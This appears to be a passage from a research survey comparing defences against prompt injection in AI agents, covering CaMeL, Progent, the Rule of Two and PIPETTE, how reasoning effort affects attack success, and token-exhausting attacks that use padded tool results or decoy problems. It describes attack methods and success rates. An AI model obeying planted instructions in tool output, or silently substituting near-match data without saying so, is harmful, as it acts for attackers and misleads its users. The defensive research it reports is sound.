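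Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. It reduced the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In several runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something close instead. The program had no step to check for this, so it continued with the wrong data. A defence against injection can therefore cause the same kind of unnoticed failure as partial data.

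In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced performance on clean tasks the most for four of the five models. This loss should shrink if models become better at planning, although even a model that plans well cannot write a program that includes instructions it has not yet read.

### Limiting the damage

Other measures limit what an attacker can reach if an attack succeeds. One is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. An agent that totals sales needs to read only one table, so it shouldn't have access to the customer list, even if the manager who uses it does. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid login may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

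Progent applies this principle to each tool call, allowing only calls that fit a policy based on the user's request. With GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacks by Ma and colleagues succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 52.4% of the time with no defence. Progent lowered the completion rate on clean tasks by at most 7 percentage points. Its developers reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2% for their own adaptive attacks, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

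Permissions alone don't prevent misuse of a permitted tool. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an agent is allowed to send email, and an attacker can use it to send out private data in a plausible message.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses such combinations of permissions. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, the rule allows an agent no more than two of three abilities in one session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Meta's example is an agent that manages an inbox by reading messages from strangers, searching private email and sending replies. An agent that needs all three abilities should work under supervision, for example by asking a person for approval.

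Under this rule, a sales agent must not send email if it reads a table outsiders can edit and has access to the customer list. That keeps the list inside the company, but fake rows can still inflate the total the agent reports to the manager. An agent with no access to private data can still delete useful files or send spam, so a diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) overstates the protection when it labels any two abilities "Safe". Meta's stated aim is only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection. Human approval is a weak substitute for the rule when forged data makes a harmful action look reasonable.

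### Better results or less harm

He and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen3-4B. These are averages over five fixed attacks:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks finished under attack | Tasks finished without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
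| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

Only PIPETTE and sandwiching improved reliability, meaning that users got more of their work done under attack than with no defence. But sandwiching only halved the attack success rate, and it fails against adaptive attacks. The comparison may overstate PIPETTE's benefit, since its developers ran the tests and none of the attacks adapted to the defences.

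MELON, CaMeL and the filters reduced harm, but agents also finished fewer tasks with them. CaMeL's tradeoff may be better than the table suggests, because an agent can finish the user's task and carry out the attacker's goal in the same run. Depending on how often this happened, the agent finished the task and the attack failed in 11% to 45% of runs without a defence and 35% to 37% of runs with CaMeL.

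Least privilege and the Rule of Two reduce harm but don't make answers more accurate. They are still worth using with a model trained to resist prompt injection, because they limit the damage from attacks that the training didn't anticipate. CaMeL suits work such as paying invoices, where the steps are predictable and one hijacked action is expensive, but it is much less suited to open-ended research.

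ChatInject attacks succeeded against Qwen3-4B 46.2% of the time, and the agent finished 31.9% of its users' tasks during these attacks. PIPETTE training lowered the attack success rate to 1.4% and raised task completion to 58.1%.

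## Reasoning effort under attack, and attacks that exhaust resources

PIPETTE trains an agent to check for attacks while it reasons, and those checks use tokens. An operator who lowers the token budget to save money may therefore also make the agent easier to attack. An attacker can also leave too few tokens for the checks by making the agent do useless work.

### More reasoning against stronger attacks

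The claim that reasoning protects a model from attacks goes back to an OpenAI study, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied how much reasoning they asked for from two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did not train either model against the attacks.

The researchers varied the attacker's effort separately from the model's reasoning effort. In one test, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore everything inside a marked block of text, which the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted a wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct result. One attack filled the block with example problems answered the way the attacker wanted, and adding more examples made it stronger. Another used a language model that revised its text after each failure, for up to 25 attempts. Stronger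 attacks succeeded more often, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

A browsing test came closer to an agent's work. The model received a factual question and a web page containing the answer, along with planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The researchers strengthened the attack by planting more instructions. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. The attack was fairly easy to resist, though, because the instruction had nothing to do with the question and the attacker didn't adapt it. The model also only had to answer, so the test provides little evidence about harmful actions.

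Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's content rules. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so resistance did not rise steadily with reasoning effort.

### Where more reasoning didn't help

More reasoning made little difference when the rule itself was unclear, because reasoning can only help a model apply a rule that exists. For example, when a request sought information with both harmful and legitimate uses, the attacking model could often reword it so that answering no longer clearly broke a rule. Open-ended requests, such as one to complete a to-do list, have a similar problem.

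Some attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased. One attack aimed to make the model give seven times the correct answer, which requires solving the problem and then multiplying, and with very little reasoning the model couldn't do both. A low attack success rate at a small reasoning budget may therefore mean that the model is too weak to do what the attacker wants.

Attackers can also target how much a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt, they called it the "Think Less" attack, that made models reason less. It worked well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview, whose reasoning it shortened less. An operator can watch for this attack by flagging unusually short reasoning.

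At every requested level of reasoning effort except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in cases near the median. The researchers describe models getting stuck in unproductive loops, and suggest that an attacker could cause these deliberately. But a confusing attack might cause both the long reasoning and the failure, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the failure.

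### Open models and visible reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 12 open models. They cut off the reasoning at budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue.

QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model, ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. Over the same range, its success at resisting prompt extraction, in which an attacker tries to obtain a secret phrase from the model's instructions, rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts explicitly told the models to ignore other instructions, and Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to having more room to recognise and apply that rule. More reasoning did not help the models refuse harmful requests, which agrees with OpenAI's finding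 about unclear rules.

These scores are based only on the final answer. When the researchers examined the reasoning instead, the trend reversed. The reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B was free of the attacker's content in about 90% of injection tests with 100 tokens, but in fewer than 20% with 16,000 tokens.

Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to write something harmful. As with repeated attacks, the chance that at least one of n independent steps goes wrong is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance that any one step does. If q is 0.1%, the chance is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. If R1-Qwen-14B, which failed in 10% of cases at 100 tokens, kept failing at the same rate per token, practically every case would fail by 16,000 tokens. The formula probably overstates the risk for long reasoning, because a model that has recognised an attack is less likely to follow it later.

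A bad step matters only if it has an effect before the model can correct it. A planted instruction does no harm if the model considers it and then rejects it. But if an attacker can read the reasoning, the attacker gets a secret as soon as the model writes it there. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. In a competition run by Gray Swan, people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

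Tool calls made during reasoning can also have immediate effects, such as sending an email that the agent can't take back. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call tools in the middle of their reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls in every test with 100 tokens for reasoning, but in about 87% of tests with 8,000. This is weak evidence about real agents, because the models had no real tools and 100 tokens leaves little room to write any call.

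### Agents with reasoning switched on and off

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents and found that reasoning made two Qwen3 models safer and two other models less safe. It replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent read a planted instruction, then let the agent continue from that same point several times with reasoning off and several times with it on.

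*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that reasoning raised attack success against Qwen-Flash in nearly every comparison. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives attack success rates with and without reasoning for several Claude models. CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a second-hand account of an earlier card, gives them for Opus 4.5. The Claude figures are for models without added safeguards.

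| Model and test | Attack success, reasoning off | Attack success, reasoning on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, four AgentDojo workplaces | 42% | 32% | Jia and colleagues |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 94% | 69% | Jia and colleagues |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 6% | 51% | Jia and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking and Slack | 62% | 80% | Jia and colleagues |
| Qwen-Flash, banking | 33.3% | 66.0% | *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* |
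| Claude Opus 4.5, coding, within 200 attempts | 17.5% | 10.0% | CoderLegion |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser | 17.8% | 31.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 4.3% | 3.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5, browser | 1.0% | 0.9% | Anthropic |

The researchers who tested Qwen-Flash suggest that reasoning makes a model better at carrying out an attacker's complex goals without making it better at spotting the attack. This might also explain Nemotron's rise from 6% to 51%, if the model was too weak to complete the attacks without reasoning. That would match the pattern OpenAI saw at small budgets.

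Reasoning also gives an agent time to change course. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, 91% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between situations, so what the agent would do was largely settled once it had read the planted instruction. With reasoning on, the figure fell to 62%, and the same situation could end either way depending on how the agent reasoned in that run.

Jia and colleagues' results may differ from OpenAI's because of the instructions. OpenAI's mathematics test marked the text that the model had to ignore. The main attack that Jia and colleagues used is written to look like a message from the user, so the agent has to choose between two requests that both look legitimate, and more time to think doesn't guarantee that it chooses correctly.

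Some published differences may also be due to chance. Jia and colleagues found that two runs from the same situation usually agreed less often when reasoning was on. On travel tasks, reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's attack success rate by 4.6 points, but a comparison using one run per condition would have shown an increase 14% of the time. Chance can't easily explain the larger differences, such as those for Nemotron and Qwen3-14B.

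For Anthropic's newer models, turning reasoning on or off has a small effect on the attack success rate compared with upgrading the model or adding safeguards outside it. Opus 5 had a much lower rate than Opus 4.8 whether reasoning was on or off. VentureBeat reports that external safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 with reasoning from 31.5% to 0.5%, and that no attack succeeded when the safeguards were used with reasoning off. Neither reasoning setting is reliably safer, so an operator who wants to change it should test the particular model both ways.

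### Attacks that run up the bill

Some attackers aim to waste an agent's resources instead of redirecting its actions. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes an attack called OverThink, which plants difficult decoy problems in text that a model retrieves. The operator then pays for the hidden reasoning tokens the model uses on the decoys. An agent can also get caught in a loop if a malicious tool keeps returning errors or requests for another check.

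Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, edited the text of a malicious tool server so that agents made long chains of unnecessary calls before receiving the correct result. Runs exceeded 60,000 tokens, and the cost of a query rose by a factor of up to 658. The answer may look normal to the user, so the bill may be the only sign of the attack. The attack also filled 35–74% of the graphics-chip memory that holds text the model has already read, which could leave less memory for other people's agents on a shared server.

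Costs rise quickly because the model rereads the whole history on every turn. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, calculate the total input over N model calls as

total input = N × P + [N(N − 1) ÷ 2] × T

where P is the length of the first prompt and T is the number of tokens that each tool result adds. Suppose the sales agent starts with 2,000 tokens, makes 20 calls and receives 1,000 tokens from each tool call. It reads 230,000 tokens in total. If an attacker pads each result to 10,000 tokens, the total becomes 1.94 million. If the attacker instead leaves the results alone but draws the run out to 40 calls, it becomes 860,000.

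Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions across six families of models, and in the worst one, the model read 14,293 times as much input as the first call contained. This ratio overstates the attack's effect, because long runs always read much more than their first prompt. The sales agent's ordinary run reads 115 times as much. Price is a better comparison: the most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, which is 136 times the $0.025 maximum for a normal one. Thousands of such sessions could be a serious expense.

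Token use may increase less in realistic conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of the agent program OpenClaw, in a setup resembling normal use, where a malicious skill raised token use by six to seven times.

These attacks can also evade defences against prompt injection, because a padded tool result can fit the task and the expected format without containing instructions to pursue a different goal. However, the attacker must control a tool that the agent already uses.

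### What a cap saves and what it costs

A cap on total tokens or money spent limits the bill, but an agent that reaches the cap stops working. An attacker may therefore be able to prevent the task from finishing by making the agent waste its budget.

Zhang and colleagues compared two spending rules on 24 jobs. The agent completed 13 with a fixed cap of $0.10 and 22 with a budget that allowed further spending when it was making progress. They also tried removing old tool results to save money. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded on two when the harness deleted the history and on 10 or 11 when the harness compressed it.

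In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed system of caps. Control software divides the task into fixed subtasks and gives each a single token budget, based partly on how many tokens ordinary runs need. Before each model call, the software sets aside the most tokens the call could use, and blocks the call if the budget is too small. Retrying a subtask doesn't renew its budget. If a subtask runs out, the agent can make a limited number of recovery attempts from a shared reserve. Total use therefore can't exceed the overall cap, provided the control software is secure.

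They tested the system on simulated customer-service and similar tasks, using three attacks at four strengths. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash without an attack and at the strongest setting of each:

| Attack | Tokens per task without caps | Tokens per task with caps | Change in success rate with caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | none |
| Padding in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
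| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

Attacks on resources also reduced success when there was no cap, so checking only spending would miss part of the harm. The agent completed 76% of tasks without an attack, 57% with the heaviest padding and 43% with four false timeouts.

The caps worked best against very large tool results. The control software also limits the size of each result, which probably explains why token use hardly rose no matter how large the attacker made the results. The caps saved only 5% of tokens against false timeouts, because error messages contain little text. Differences of a few points in success rate could be due to chance. The 14-point drop under heavy padding is less likely to be, and the caps saved only 22.5% of tokens there.

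An operator can avoid some of this conflict by choosing what to cap. When the extra tokens come from rereading padded results, limiting the size of each result and the number of calls reduces them without restricting reasoning. An attack like OverThink inflates the reasoning itself, so stopping it may require a reasoning cap. That cap will also cut off some legitimate reasoning on hard problems, and it may make prompt injection easier against models such as Qwen3.

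### Testing scarcity and attacks together

Several of these experiments combine resources with attacks. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and the strength of the attack together, but mostly measured answers to questions. Chen and colleagues ran tool-calling agents with and without caps at several attack strengths. Their attacks wasted tokens but didn't try to make the agent act for the attacker.

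Their results give a rough test of whether the two stresses make each other worse. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the caps alone did not lower the overall success rate, and heavy padding alone lowered it from 76% to 57%. If the effects were additive, the capped agent under attack would also have completed 57% of tasks. It completed 43%, which is 14 points lower than the separate effects would predict.

This happened only at the heaviest level of padding. At the three lower levels, the capped agent did as well as the uncapped one or slightly better. The system also changed several things besides the token budget, including how the agent recovered from errors, so the caps may not be the only cause.

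A more direct experiment would run one agent at several token budgets, with and without prompt injection, and record both attack success and completed tasks. It would also need AgentDojo's check that the agent is able to carry out the attacker's goal, repeated at each budget.

One very large tool result raised an agent's average token use from 179,400 to 912,800 per task. Caps and other controls held the average to about 211,000, but the agent's success rate was 3 percentage points lower than without them.
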